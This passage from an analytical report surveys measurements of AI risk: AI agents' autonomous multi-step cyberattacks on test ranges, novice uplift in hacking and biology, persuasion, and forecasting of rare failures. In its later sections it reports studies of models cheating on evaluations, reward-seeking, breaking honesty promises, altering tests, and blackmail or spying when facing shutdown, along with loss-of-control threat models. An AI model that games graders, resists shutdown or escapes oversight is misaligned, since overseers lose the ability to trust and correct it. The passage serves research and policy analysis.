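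How much of this a threshold misses depends on which compute the law counts. The introductory text of the EU AI Act includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, and California's law also counts later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main initial training run, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1 percent more compute. That count leaves out more of what makes a model capable as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

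## Controlled tests in cyberattack, biology and persuasion

Training compute and general test scores measure danger only indirectly. Researchers have also tested how well AI performs, or helps people perform, tasks that resemble three kinds of harm: breaking into computer networks, making biological weapons and changing political opinions. The effects of added capability differed widely. In under two years, models went from completing a few steps of a simulated cyberattack to completing whole attacks. In biology, AI models from 2025 helped novices a great deal with written problems but made no clear difference to whether they finished a series of laboratory tasks. In persuasion, ten times the training compute added less than two percentage points to the average change in opinion.

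### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one, the model starts with access to a corporate network and must work through a 32-step attack without human help. A second range imitates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has 7 steps.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed in the corporate network scenario rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker needs more money to get this improvement, but no extra skill. Returns still diminish, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps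 with the first 10 million tokens and only about 6 more with the next 90 million.

The steps are not equally hard. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but that work would have taken an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. (AISI later raised its estimate to 20 hours.) On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past the third.

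Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

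By the summer, an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, could also complete the corporate attack. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated it jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded six and seven times. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack on average.

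### How steady gains in steps become completed attacks

The table compares the average number of steps completed and the number of full attacks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The last column shows how often a model with that average would complete the attack if all 32 steps were equally hard.

| Model | Average steps | Complete attacks | Expected if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
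| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Strongest US models by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best | 80% |

The last column applies the earlier arithmetic for long tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It then completes *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps on average, and the whole attack with probability *p*³². An average of 16 steps corresponds to a *p* of 95.3 percent, and an average of 22 steps to 97.6 percent. An improvement of a little over two percentage points per step therefore more than doubles the chance of a complete attack, from 22 to 46 percent. At the low end, going from an average of 1.7 steps to 9.8 raises the expected completion rate only from practically zero to 5 percent.

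Every model completed fewer attacks than this formula predicts, probably because failures cluster at a few hard steps, as they seem to in METR's tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stall like this because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long task. When one hard step blocks most attempts, a new model that gets past it can complete many more attacks, even if its other skills have barely changed.

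Ten attempts per model give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model that completes the attack 30 percent of the time has about a one in seven chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so the difference between Kimi K3 and the first version of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. The difference between no successes and 6 or 7 is too large to be due to chance.

The same pattern appears in a test where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks and get partial credit for progress. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models did so on an average of 20. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* likewise describes GPT-5.3-Codex as strong on individual hacking tasks but unable to complete any of Irregular's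 longer scenarios.

How risk grows depends on whether a partial attack does any damage. If intruders can steal valuable data halfway through, harm should rise fairly smoothly with the number of steps a model can complete. If they need control of the whole network, harm should stay low through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

### What the missing defenders leave unknown

AISI points out that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that setting off alarms carries no penalty. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network might not have. The results therefore show that the best models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access, but not how well they would do against well-defended ones.

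Detection could change the results a great deal. Suppose defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing each step and throwing the intruder out. An attacker who makes no mistakes would then complete 32 steps 52 percent of the time. That falls to 19 percent if the chance is 5 percent, and to 3 percent if it is 10 percent. Extra inference compute might also help less on a live network than on AISI's ranges. Failed actions on the ranges only use up tokens, but on a live network they give defenders more to notice.

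Developers' own assessments suggest that defences no longer stop the strongest models reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. A model that can find a way into a well-protected system may still be unable to stay undetected while staff respond. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges.

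Cheating may also have made the scores somewhat too high. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Cyber time horizons

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. Peters (2025) recalls in *Extending cyber task horizons* that he estimated a horizon of 6 minutes in June of that year, meaning that the best models had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person 6 minutes. He relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take people, and all of his longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Lyptus Research later used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated a horizon of about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

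| Source | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Up to June 2025 | 50% | 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

The horizon grows 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI's newer figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates from METR's software tasks at the same success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted.

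AISI cannot say by how much, because its tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Experts timed just over a third of all the tasks, and AISI used estimates for the rest.

These horizons also depend on how much inference compute a model may use. AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon grew sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, which fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. Lyptus Research similarly found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens, an exponent of about 0.76.

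AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* finds that the success rate on the same kinds of tasks rises logarithmically with the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

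Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. No model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

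Extra tokens again help less where a model cannot easily check its own work. On a test of medical conversations, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Even in hacking, the number of tokens used per success eventually rises with the budget, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a mistake it cannot recover from.

### Novice hackers with chatbots and with agents

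A model's performance on its own does not show how much it helps a person. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND to measure this help. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attacks on test systems. Only half could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

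Most of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped novices most at the beginning, by giving them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times.

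A few months later, the same research group gave the challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

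The apparent threshold may reflect better models, the change from advising a person to carrying out the work themselves, or both. The comparison cannot separate these effects. At least one agent also saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. Still, people who could not complete these attacks with the chatbots of 2025 could have done so in April 2026 by installing a publicly available program. A trial that finds little effect may become a poor guide to the risk within months.

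### Written problems in biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) recounts. That result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do something they could not do without it. Two trials with models from 2025 tested this, one with written and computer-based problems and the other in a laboratory.

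In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of these conditions, usually on a single task.

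Access to AI raised average accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives 4.16 as the increase in accuracy, but it is the increase in the odds.

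Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On one virology test, novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI, while experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored higher with more time.

AI models working alone often did even better than novices who used AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. Participants did not always know which answers to trust or how to get the best ones, so how much AI helped them depended partly on their own judgement. Safeguards were a smaller obstacle, since about 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

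AI did not help participants with one long virology problem. Those without AI scored slightly higher, at 58 percent, than those with it, at 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the published paper that contained the key method. They suggest that AI usually helps by finding and explaining the right source, and these participants already had that source. Errors in the instructions and refusals by some models make this result less reliable.

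Most earlier trials with written work found no significant benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two such results, from a 2024 comparison of 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, however, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.70 times as well with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. This is one of the few direct comparisons of stronger and weaker models in this field, and it suggests that the benefit had begun to rise with capability. Anthropic's trials of this kind often had fewer than a dozen participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

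### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

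The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they combined all tasks in a statistical model, AI appeared to make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling, but they make a much larger effect unlikely.

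AI did help people get further. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had reached that point. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Similarly, before the first complete attack on the corporate network range, models got through more steps but never reached the end.

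Practical skill explains part of the gap between written and laboratory results. People learn to keep cells free of contamination and to judge by eye whether they are healthy more easily from a demonstration than from text. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

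But a lack of practical skill cannot be the whole explanation, because AI helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. It helped little with assembling DNA, which requires more planning and analysis, because models often gave participants the wrong sequences or materials, and novices could not easily recognise these mistakes. The AI group ordered materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

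Better models may remove some of these obstacles faster than others. More accurate models would make fewer errors in choosing materials, so that obstacle could disappear quickly. Better text alone may help less with skills that people learn by watching and practising. In hacking, agents got around the limits of novices by doing the work themselves. Doing the same in a laboratory would require automated equipment or a person who can carry out instructions reliably.

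A real attempt would also have more stages at which it could fail. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. But the trial may also understate the risk. The models it used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

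Evidence on newer models is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether an early version of its Beam model helped a novice plan the production of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Reflection judged the plans against 14 elements that a successful plan would need, but nobody tested them in a laboratory, and the results are not statistically significant. The company has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

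### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with an AI model instructed to change their mind. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

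Across the 19 models tested, whose training compute ranged from about 7 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^26 operations, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 percentage points to the change in opinion, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The response is logarithmic, so a hundred times the compute would add about 3.2 points.

To isolate the effect of compute, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open-weight models the same further training for conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. This is the best estimate of the effect of scale alone, and it covers a roughly 5,000-fold range of compute.

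Among models that companies had trained for conversation themselves, the increase was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Returns may have flattened at the top of the range, but the interval also includes the full effect seen in the other group. Differences in training could hide a real benefit from compute. GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 at 10.5 or Grok 3 at 9.1, although both probably used several times as much compute.

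Post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining, mattered more to persuasiveness than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. According to the fitted curve, getting the same gain from scale alone would take about 160 times the compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train. The method added only 0.6 points on average for models that companies had already trained extensively, so its returns also seem to diminish.

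The table compares the other methods they tested.

| Change | Added effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 points |
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.6 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

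Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A more persuasive model can therefore do harm both by changing opinions and by spreading false information. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change in opinion.

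A propagandist would gain far more from reaching additional people than from using a larger model. Talking to ten times as many people produces ten times the total change in opinion if they respond the same way, while ten times the training compute produces about 16 percent more if the starting effect is 10 points. But reaching people may be the harder part. The participants were paid to start a conversation with the AI, and many members of the public would ignore it. The experiments also measured survey answers rather than votes or other behaviour, and their newest models date from early 2025.

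### Response shapes and their ranges

The three fields yield several response shapes, but the researchers varied different things and covered different ranges.

| Outcome | What varied | Range | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on single hacking tasks | Tokens per attempt | Up to 50 million | Roughly logarithmic |
| Cyber time horizon | Tokens per attempt | 2.5 to 50 million | Close to a power law, exponent about 0.65 |
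| Steps in the corporate attack | Tokens per attempt | 10 to 100 million | Up to 59% more, no plateau |
| Complete corporate attacks | Successive models | August 2024 to August 2026 | None until April 2026, then up to 7 of 10 |
| Written biology problems | AI or no AI | Models from 2025 | 5% to 17% correct |
| Central laboratory tasks | AI or no AI | Models from mid-2025 | No detectable change |
| Change in political opinion | Training compute | About 60,000-fold | Logarithmic, 1.6 points per tenfold |

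Only the persuasion experiments isolate the effect of training compute, because they include models that received identical further training. The hacking tests clearly show how extra inference compute affects a given model's performance. But the models that first completed whole attacks differed from their predecessors in size, training data and methods, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of these.

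The two main biology trials compare having AI with not having it, and a straight line, a logarithm and a threshold all fit two points equally well. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and the same tasks would help distinguish between them. The new trial would need more participants or easier tasks, because with success rates near 6 percent, even a doubling could go unnoticed.

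## Measurements of misbehaviour as models and their use grow

A model can do harm even when nobody asks it to, for example by lying to its user, cheating on a task or giving dangerous advice. The expected yearly harm from such failures has the same form as the earlier equation for misuse, with uses in place of attempts:

*H* = *n* × *p* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of uses a year, *p* the chance of misbehaviour per use and *h* the average damage per failure. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. If developers then halve the failure rate while use quadruples, the count doubles to 2,000.

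None of the three quantities follows directly from a capability score. Use depends on price and demand, and damage depends on what people let the model control. A false statement in a chat may waste a few minutes, while the same mistake by an agent with access to a company's servers could destroy the company's data.

If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the expected number of failures. For *n* independent uses that each fail with probability *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance is 0.1 percent over a million uses and 63 percent over a billion. Over ten billion uses, a failure is almost certain, and halving *p* still leaves a 99 percent chance.

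Ordinary tests are far too small to measure such rates. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which would be 3 million failures in a billion uses.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It relies on the randomness in a model's answers, which means that a model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

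Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. The statistical theory of extreme values gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. Extending it to larger *n* gives

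−ln *Q*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^(−*c*),

where the fit determines *K* and *c*. In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

The worst prompt becomes 100 times as dangerous in the first step but only 7 times as dangerous in the last. Total risk also depends on how many prompts people send, because the chance that at least one produces the behaviour can be high even if no single prompt works reliably.

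Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written prompts for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

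The method also worked for actions that a model might take against its developers' wishes. Jones and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They then varied the standing instructions that set the model up for a particular job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

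The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but popular models answer billions of queries a day. They also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and that assumption fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses. Each fit applies to one model, so the method predicts the effect of more use but not of more capability.

### Random and consistent failures

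The same failure rate can be more dangerous when failures occur together in the same runs. Suppose an act of sabotage takes five harmful steps. A model that takes each step independently 10 percent of the time completes all five in one run out of 100,000. A model that pursues a harmful goal throughout 10 percent of its runs takes harmful steps just as often, but it completes the sabotage in one run out of ten.

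Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and all variance if its answers scatter around the right one. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. To measure it, Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

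The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their error was. Harder questions take longer, but this does not fully explain the pattern, because the random share was also larger in longer attempts at the same question. Those longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the share of errors that were random decreased on easy questions, but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. This share can rise even when random error decreases. For example, if bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance, the random part of the error, falls from 0.20 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15 but the random share rises from 50 to 67 percent.

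Random errors are easier to reduce by repetition than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. An agent often cannot average repeated attempts, because it cannot take back an email or a payment and try again.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is weaker for cases where training rewards the wrong thing, since nearly all their tasks had a clear correct answer. They acknowledge that if the reward is badly chosen, the gap between what developers reward and what developers actually want could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

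### Reward-seeking over a training run

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward, rather than on what its users or developers want. This is hard to detect because the two usually lead to the same behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is reward-seeking by changing its beliefs. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty; in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so the copies cannot simply imitate an example. If each copy follows the grader's supposed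 preference, the model is reward-seeking.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
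|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply less honest. Its behaviour depended much more on the grader, which is dangerous if the grader makes mistakes or if the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

A second experiment used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The shift towards the grader was stronger on some tasks than on others.

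It is unclear how widely this result applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, that did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 may have been trained differently in many ways, so the comparison does not show why the results differ. The o3 results also come from a single run and do not show how the released model behaves.

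The content of training matters. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on programming tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, with no change in the model's size.

### Why training spreads unintended traits

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to earn higher rewards, even if nobody meant to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

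Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* records whether an answer has the trait, *w* is the factor by which training changes the answer's weight, and *w̄* is the average of *w*.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. Those answers succeed 60 percent of the time, the others succeed 40 percent of the time, and each round of training doubles the weight of successful answers. The covariance between the trait and the weight is 0.032. Dividing that by the average weight of 1.44 shows that the trait's share rises by 2.2 percentage points in the first round. If new tasks keep offering the same advantage, the share reaches about half after ten rounds and 78 percent after twenty. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with a common form of reinforcement learning, their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed.

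Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a related framework. It divides the change in a trait among the training pressures that cause it, so that developers can find and remove the pressures that spread harmful traits. The researchers checked the framework on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in 1 percent of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first, and the variety required follows roughly a power law in that initial rarity. This is a hypothesis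 about real models, not a measurement. If it is right, two training runs with the same compute could produce very different amounts of reward-seeking, depending on how varied their tasks are.

### Compute and the risk of losing control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the probability and the severity of a loss of control rise with compute. An AI agent needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape human control, and models acquire more of these skills as developers use more compute. Other skills, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, increase the damage an escaped agent could do. If 1 percent more compute raised the probability by 0.3 percent and the severity by 0.4 percent, ten times the compute would raise expected harm fivefold.

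The argument also draws on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A reward only approximates what developers want. Pursuing it helps at first, but a more capable system finds more ways to raise the reward without doing what they intended. A programming agent might first learn to write better code because that passes more tests, and later learn to alter the tests.

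The probability of losing control is the chance that an agent tends to act against human intentions, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. More compute very likely raises the chance of success, but several experiments suggest that the tendency depends heavily on how developers train a model.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with examples that reward traits such as truthfulness. The model scored 0.607 on a test of these traits, while a model trained with the same compute on only the usual data scored 0.406. The model trained on the added examples also did better on alignment tests that others had built, including one for deceptive tool use, which the added examples did not cover.

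Training on explanations can have an even larger effect. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study that placed AI agents in scenarios where they faced shutdown and could resort to blackmail or spying. After the researchers trained models first on documents explaining the values they should follow and then on examples of good behaviour, harmful behaviour fell from 54 to 7 percent in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. The researchers had not tested whether the improvement survives heavy reinforcement learning, during which Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew.

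Comparisons between different models are less favourable. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people in difficult circumstances, such as migrants without legal status. An AI judge scored the advice from 1 to 5 on feasibility (whether the person could follow it) and on safety (how safe it would be to follow). Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility (3.63 against 2.92) but slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95). The four weakest models gave the least safe advice, with safety scores of about 2, and no model scored above 3.1. Safety therefore improved with general ability among the weaker models and then mostly levelled off. These failures are poor judgement rather than the pursuit of a harmful goal, so they provide little evidence about loss of control.

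Harmful tendencies can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it refused harmful requests at least as well as the ordinary model, unless the prompt made the situation look graded. Its failure rate in real use would depend on how often people's tasks resemble the flawed ones. If such a model misbehaved in 20 percent of graded-looking tasks and 0.1 percent of others, raising the share of graded-looking tasks from 1 to 10 percent would increase its overall rate from 0.3 to 2.1 percent.

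These experiments are evidence against the idea that more compute by itself makes models more inclined to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues also think the link between compute and misbehaviour depends on design, and propose systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, which they expect to become safer with more compute. For the agents that developers build today, however, risk falls only if training reduces harmful tendencies faster than ability grows. If the share of agents with a harmful tendency fell from 10 to 2 percent while their chance of success rose from 1 to 20 percent, the probability of losing control would still quadruple, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

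## Records of real-world harm

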